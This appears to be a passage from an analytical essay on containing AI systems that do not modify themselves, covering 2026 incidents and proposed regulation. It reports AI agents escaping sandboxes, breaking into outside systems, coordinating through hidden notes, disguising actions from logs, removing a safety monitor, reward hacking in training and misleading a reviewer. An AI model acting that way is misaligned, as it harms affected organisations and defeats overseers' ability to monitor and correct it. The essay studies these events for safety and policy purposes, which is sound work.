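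OpenAI then ended the test, shut down the research model, locked away its weights and paused part of its training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stronger isolation and wider use of programs that monitor a model's written reasoning. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the scaffold and instructions of its public products. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that the same weights can be much less dangerous with a different scaffold and instructions.

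METR's investigation is the best independent evidence, but its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. They did not examine the planned fixes or the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

### Whether the agents had changed themselves

OpenAI does not report that any agent edited its own weights. The agents broke into Hugging Face with abilities they already had from training, so a ban on editing weights would not have prevented the attack. But some of what happened counts as self-modification under the definition used here.

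Memory is one example. Agents left notes in shared systems, often as reminders for themselves, and other agents found and used them. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting each sandbox after its run would not have removed these notes, because they were stored elsewhere. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so the shared notes were also a modest form of self-improvement.

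Training also changed the agents. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it, earning a high reward that reinforced this behaviour. The agent's own action thus helped change the model's weights. OpenAI had approved the training process but had not intended it to teach this behaviour. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have contributed to what the research model did in July.

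This may also explain why the research model's agents set up a new message board within days of the first being wiped. OpenAI had trained the model while the first board was in use, so the habit may already have been in its weights, where deleting the notes could not remove it.

But some copies read the board, described the activity as unethical and refused to join in, even though they had the same weights as the copies that took part.

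METR's and OpenAI's accounts of how far agents managed to falsify their records are hard to reconcile. METR found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The difference matters because a monitor can't catch actions that are missing from its records.

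### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. In a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents, all involving a test environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs.

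The Claude models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. They used the connection to gain unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the organisations had not noticed. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find the three incidents until 23 and 24 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

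Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day it began the review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also reports a temporary halt in training, tighter security and organisational changes. These incidents are evidence about systems that can't modify themselves, because a model can use a connection that is already open without changing itself. They also show that a developer can overlook a break-in for three months.

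### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Scientific American reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

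AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they did not break out of their sandboxes. One tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. Others sent people malicious files or planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with no known real-world harm.

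AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour and began an investigation. It asked for "caution and nuance" in interpreting the results, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Neither model is on sale in the configuration AISI tested. Nothing suggests that the agents altered their weights or scaffolds, but they left behind accounts and materials that later agents could use, much like the notes in July.

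AISI has also tested the skills an AI would need to copy itself onto other machines. Models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that the tests are simplified and controlled, so success on them does not mean a model could replicate itself in the real world. A real attempt would need many steps to work in a row. If there were five steps and each worked 60% of the time, all five would work about 8% of the time, although an agent could keep trying until someone noticed. In July, OpenAI's agents took some of the steps such an attempt would require, including stealing credentials and running code on outside servers, but OpenAI does not report that they copied any model weights.

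### The September pause

On 20 September, a configuration error let an OpenAI agent get online during a training run that was supposed to have no internet access, and the agent contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, discovery had come about 11 days after the agents regained internet access.

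Stopping the agent took longer, about two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). If the alert was among the most severe, this was well outside the 30 minutes that OpenAI had set for such alerts in August. The only outside contact described is with the chatbot. This was a training run, so the model's weights were changing at the time. It is unclear whether training had rewarded the agent for going online, but the configuration error would have existed either way.

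OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains these models without access to the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents found no easy way to get online without its monitors detecting their activity.

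The day before OpenAI announced this, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a more worrying result from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

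More cases have come to light since. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* mentions a GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor during internal coding work. This would be self-modification if the monitor was part of the agent's own scaffold. AndreyEx's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claim. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

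### Serious failures or correctable errors

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls these incidents a "significant loss of control" and says the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI says the agents gained administrator access to one research cluster, so Russell may be overstating the scale, but losing control of even one cluster is serious. The agents gained this access without becoming more intelligent than the models OpenAI had trained.

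Better models also seem harder to contain. OpenAI reported in July that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a new, more persistent model often kept looking for ways to act outside it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

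A threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout is more hopeful in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. He points out that the companies found these weaknesses during tests, before criminals could widely use similar techniques. Security teams have long dealt with systems whose settings allow what their written rules forbid. In most of these cases developers had also switched off safeguards, and in July they had unintentionally set impossible tasks. Developers could correct all of this, and people regained control each time.

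OpenAI offers further evidence for this reading. When it replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well they would catch a new kind of attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

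The first premise still stands under the weaker standard of safety, since nothing that happened was close to a catastrophe. The support is limited because the agents were pursuing a test score and made little effort to hide from people. An AI that was trying to gain power might have used the same access more patiently. The third premise has less support, because OpenAI failed to prevent its agents from keeping notes that nobody had reviewed, or from learning to break rules in training.

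### Trials that could decide between the readings

Anthropic counted six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI counted ten out of 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI gave its agents internet access and included failed attempts, so the two rates measure different things. Neither rate shows how often a billing agent with normal safeguards would do something similar.

A better trial would give the same tasks to successive models inside the containment that developers use for real work. Independent testers would count attempted and successful escapes separately, and time how long people took to stop each attempt. If set-up errors are the main problem, successful escapes should become rare as developers fix those errors, and stay rare when a stronger model arrives. If the models' ability is the main problem, each new model should find new ways out.

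The trial would have to be large. At 95% confidence, 122 clean runs would rule out only rates above about 2.4%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 23,500 would take about 70,000 clean runs.

Testers could also delete all notes and shared files between runs for half of the agents and let the other half keep them. If both halves escaped equally often, preventing this kind of self-modification would add little to safety. Testers should also plant some weaknesses that appear to be unmonitored, to catch an AI that behaves well only when watched.

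## How useful a fixed system is, and whether developers would keep to the restriction

Even if containment works well in such trials, developers will adopt it only if the contained system is worth running. The fourth premise is that a fixed system still does enough valuable work. The fifth is that developers keep to the restriction even when they could gain by dropping it.

### Work that leaves the system unchanged

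Most professional work doesn't require an AI to modify itself. An agent that repairs billing software, analyses sales records or searches for promising drugs can finish the job with the same weights, scaffold and stored memory it started with. It can also reason at length and write temporary scripts, because the restriction applies only to changes that outlast the job. Commercial models already work much like this. Developers don't let them edit their own weights while serving customers, and many people pay to use them.

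Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks tools without this combination could still transform medicine, speed up science and improve education. A fixed human-level system can have all three properties, so it should be at least as useful as these tools. However, the tools' benefits are a forecast, and Aguirre would stop developers from building the human-level system at all.

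### Work that the restriction slows

A fixed system can learn on the job, but someone has to approve what it has learned before it can use it. Suppose the billing agent's notes would raise the share of jobs it finishes correctly by one percentage point a month. If people review the notes monthly, the agent is on average about half a point behind one that uses its notes immediately. Weekly reviews would reduce the gap to about a tenth of a point. The delay matters much more in work that changes quickly. An agent that defends a network against attackers who change their methods every hour would benefit little from notes approved a month later.

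Human review can also be worthwhile when a system tunes its own tools. If an engineer takes half an hour to review a saved script, and the script saves a minute on each of 1,000 daily jobs, it saves more than 30 times the review time on the first day. Human approval might have been practical even for the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds, since one engineer spending half an hour on each new agent would have needed 40 hours.

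The restriction reduces a system's usefulness far more in AI research, which aims to produce lasting changes to models. Omohundro and Karnofsky most wanted limited systems to help with this research, because they hoped such systems would make later ones safe.

### AI agents that reduced alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this hope. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, with roughly two to seven billion weights. The ten included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then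 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and the others' results, chooses a training method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it works.
2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects the method if it uses test data, imitates a stronger model's answers or doesn't match the paper.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
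4. A separate program tests the result and posts the score where all five agents can see it.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that training closed. If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% after, training has closed half the gap. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. An agent therefore needed an improvement on every test to score above zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

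For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further study still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced misbehaviour in almost all the automated audits, which are designed to provoke it over one to five turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' winning score was the best of about 150, which favours lucky results. At about $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents working for 6.4 hours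 cost about $128, less than the study paid a researcher for one hour.

A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases and may have missed tricks that it would not recognise as cheating.

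The result applies to failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if no agent sabotages the work, its results could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then release a misaligned successor while believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes. They expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. A fixed system is therefore useful for some safety research now, but there is much less evidence that it can do the research that Omohundro's and Karnofsky's plans most depend on.

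### Whether training another model breaks the restriction

The agents in the main experiment did not modify themselves, because none of the small models was going to replace Opus 4.8. That would change if Anthropic used one of the agents' methods on the next Claude, and a person would have to review the method first.

A second experiment came closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, the early model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The weaker model had done much of the measured alignment work on the stronger one, but nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training.

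If the researchers test such a model and then delete it, nothing has changed permanently. If the developer wants to release it, people have to approve the data. The winning solution used about 2,400 examples, so one person could read all of them in 40 hours at a minute each. That is much easier than checking a million records from a billing agent. The reviewer still couldn't predict every effect of the examples from reading them, so the model would also need independent tests.

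An exemption for safety research would be risky, because the same procedure can serve other aims. If someone replaced the safety tests with tests of programming skill, the five agents would search for ways to make the model a better programmer. Anthropic's rules contain such an exemption, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now bars it from research on future models for 14 days but lets it do safety work in that time.

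The restriction could also make the research agents less effective. They kept notes of what they had tried and read each other's results in a shared forum. When the researchers removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each version ran only once, so this is weak evidence. A developer could keep most of the benefit by treating the whole 48 hours as one job and deleting the notes at the end. The developer would have to watch the forum during that time, since OpenAI's agents used a message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face.

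### What a developer loses by abstaining alone

Even a very useful fixed system may be less useful than one that helps to build its successor. Arbital leaves open whether a developer that gave up self-improvement could still come first. The answer depends on how much capability self-modification adds and at what stage. If it adds little until AI is far above human level, a careful developer with more computers could stay ahead. If it adds a lot early on, staying ahead might take an unreasonable amount of effort.

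METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration and attributed 80% of it to AI. These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much a developer would lose by giving up AI help today. Suppose a developer with a three-month lead gives up all help from AI, while its rivals get as much help as Anthropic does.

| Rivals' speed, compared with the old pace | Speed of the developer without AI help | How long a three-month lead lasts |
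|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 16 months |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 7.5 months |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 5.6 months |

A developer using a fixed system gives up less than this, because the system can still help with research as long as people review the lasting changes. If review halved AI's contribution, the developer would progress at 1.6 times the old pace in the middle case, and a three-month lead would last 15 months. That is long enough to do a good deal of safety research, but few developers have a three-month lead. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

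So far, developers have paused for weeks at a time. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and has paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" and says no incident prompted it. Over roughly the same period, Google released four Gemini 4 models.

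Companies also seem to want to keep the advantage that self-improvement gives them. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accusing Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a "competitive advantage". It also quotes the filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, in which the company warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The institute is campaigning against Anthropic here, but a company's warning to investors about its own business is reasonably good evidence.

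Whether developers would abstain together depends on what each would gain by racing while the other abstains. Suppose a developer values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both abstain, 8 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if it abstains alone. If the chance that the rival abstains is q, abstaining is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 8q + 4(1 − q). Abstaining is better if q is greater than two thirds, so reliable information about the rival could be enough to stop the race. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is better whatever the rival does, and only a penalty would change that.

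Many people at these companies seem to think they are in the first situation. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind, signed a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Signing a statement requires little sacrifice, though, and investors may value racing alone more than the signatories do.

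### Checking that rivals abstain

Large training runs are the easiest part to check. Aguirre proposes that developers measure and report all the computation they use, with limits built into specialised AI chips. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so governments could enforce the limits through the supply chain.

It is much harder to check what an AI is doing on those chips. A model designing its successor uses the same hardware as one answering customers, and an agent that rewrites its scaffold may need hardly any extra computation. Inspectors would therefore need access to the developer's records of who approved which changes. If 5% of lasting changes had no proper approval, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling would not catch changes that the developer or the agent had left out of the records.

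METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot about how a company uses AI in research, but also that the company can limit what they publish when access is voluntary. *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) calls for auditors, not companies, to decide what to examine, and for auditors to publish their findings independently.

Employees can also reveal violations. If 500 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is below 1%. Staff do sometimes speak out even when it harms their own interests. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. But automation reduces the number of people who know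 what a project is doing.

An agreement between the United States and China would need checks that work without much trust. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) calls for more investment in hardware verification for this purpose, which implies that the technology is not ready. Christiano argued in the Arbital discussion that even if developers stopped all their outside competitors, an AI inside the project could secretly build a competitor of its own. The developer would therefore have to inspect its own project as carefully as those of its rivals.

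### Limits that companies have set for themselves

An early rule against self-improvement came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, where Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, agreed on several "red lines" for AI. Under one of these, no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it is very close to requiring a fixed system and banning unauthorised copying. The researchers also called on governments to register large training runs, but their statement was not binding. A later appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has more than 300 prominent supporters and asks for international red lines in general.

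Companies have mostly set thresholds of ability and require more safeguards once a model crosses them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, or when it has produced a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI must strengthen security at High and halt further development at Critical until it has defined adequate safeguards. It has released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has reached High.

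The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework includes a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost. If a model reaches it, the framework calls for tighter security and a safety review. Anthropic's threshold is based on how much AI has accelerated progress, and the company may soon cross it, though that would not necessarily stop development. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

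This condition illustrates the fifth premise well. A company that will pause only if it has a significant lead won't pause when the race is close, which is when competition makes developers most likely to take risks. In all three cases, the company also tests its own models and decides whether they have crossed the line.

OpenAI has since asked for outside rules. Arab 48's *أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that, in proposals of 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and clear criteria for slowing or stopping development. It also said that fully autonomous self-improvement should not be a goal until developers know they can do it safely. In the meantime, OpenAI wants automated researchers, under human supervision, to help make each generation of AI safer than the last.

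### Rules that others have proposed

Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to BOL News, he is concerned that an AI could independently develop a more capable successor beyond meaningful human oversight. This narrow ban would leave today's AI-assisted research legal, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say their systems cannot yet do all of the research alone. But it would give developers a reason to keep a person in the process who does very little, such as an engineer who approves 200 edits in a morning.

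Aguirre proposes preventing the development of systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the highest human level, whether or not they can modify themselves. Governments would cap the computation used to train a model and to run it. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been negligent. The cap on running models would also limit the number of copies, which a ban on self-modification doesn't do.

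Amodei's November essay proposes a law to slow the loop down, which he compares to the control rods of a nuclear reactor. Each new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would allow at most four to six generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

How much research effort a developer loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how often it produces a better one. Suppose it does so every 90 days, each model is four index points better than the last, and each point adds about 9% to research effort, as in the survey-based estimate given earlier. While the developer waits, it has to work with the previous model and loses about 29% of its research effort. Averaged over the 90 days, the loss is about 5% for a 14-day wait, 19% for a 60-day wait, and 29% for a 90-day wait. If every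 developer has to wait, none falls behind the others. However, the rule seems to apply only to newly trained models, so a developer might be able to use an agent with a much better scaffold without waiting.

Twenty-two leaders, mostly heads of state and government, published the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. It asks companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set and verify standards and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. The call says that AI must remain under human control but doesn't mention self-improvement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not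 sign it.

The AI Safety Connect statement followed three days later and fills part of this gap. It calls for governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. The limits would start from the companies' own thresholds, but someone else would verify them. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe. This would include systems used only internally, which matters because AI research happens inside the company before any release. The statement leaves the level of the threshold and the penalties to later negotiations.

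US Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to temporarily ban self-improving AI (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026). The ban would carry criminal penalties and last until federal safeguards exist (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity.

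The Sanders and Casar bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate it. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. People could apparently keep using models already on the market, as long as nobody changed them. This would come close to putting the claim about fixed systems into law, although the sponsors' aim is to prevent superintelligence.

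| Rule or proposal | What it limits | Who judges | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Copying or improvement without human approval and help | Governments, helped by registration | No set penalty |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Further development at the Critical level | OpenAI | OpenAI halts until it has defined safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Use of models that can automate AI research | Google DeepMind | Tighter security and a safety review |
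| Anthropic's policy | Risks from greatly accelerated research | Anthropic | No automatic pause |
| Bengio's ban | Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement | Not specified in the news report | Not specified in the news report |
| Aguirre's proposal | AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Governments | Strict liability for harm; chips enforce the caps |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next | A qualified agency | Not specified in the news report |
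| Heads of government | Release without testing | Independent evaluators, perhaps a new UN institution | None |
| AI Safety Connect | Recursive self-improvement above a common threshold | An independent authority and auditors | Enforcement powers, with penalties still to be settled |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all work on large models | A new federal department | Up to 20 years in prison; bans from the industry |

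Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with a violation. Both versions of the bill are in committee, and neither is likely to become law soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But the Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing of new models, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

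### Objections to a ban

Some people who responded to Bengio's call doubted that governments could enforce it, because that would require monitoring AI training and computing infrastructure around the world. The usual reply is that the most advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. This is a good reply for large training runs but a weaker one for changes to scaffolds and memory. Still, a law could be useful without catching every small developer, since the companies with the most capable models are few and well known.

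Enforcement also depends on the penalty. If breaking the rule is worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors catch one violation in five, the fine has to exceed $50 billion for violations to lose money on average. Few governments would impose such a fine. Prison sentences might deter executives more, because the company can't serve the sentence for them.

International enforcement is a bigger problem. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη εποπτεία* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote a paper calling for international agreements on highly capable AI. But Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. Without such an agreement, American critics of a domestic ban can argue that it would only hand the lead to other countries. If the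 US lead over China is six to twelve months, a 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of it. That risk is also a reason to start with modest rules, which the United States could tighten if China accepted similar ones.

Another objection is that a ban would prohibit too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The bill also restricts systems that could help create superintelligence, which might include an ordinary coding agent. A rule against lasting, unreviewed changes would avoid this problem because it restricts what developers let a system do rather than what it might be able to do.

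A pause on all modification could also hurt safety. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a large model apparently couldn't retrain the model to fix it. Research on small models could continue because, by the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with seven billion weights would reach 10²⁵ operations only after training on about 240 trillion tokens, far more than such models normally need. Agents like those in Chen and colleagues' main experiment could therefore keep looking for better methods, but developers couldn't apply those methods to the models that matter most. An exception for repairs, with outside approval of each one, would solve this but give the regulator more work.

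The regulator might also fail. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei's plan relies on officials whose motives nobody has examined. He adds that only established companies can afford the lawyers, so the rules would protect them from new competitors. Governments could limit that advantage by applying the rules only above a high threshold of computation, which most start-ups never reach. The problem of officials' motives is harder to solve, but independent auditors who can publish their findings would at least make it easier to notice when a regulator favours the companies it is supposed to restrain.
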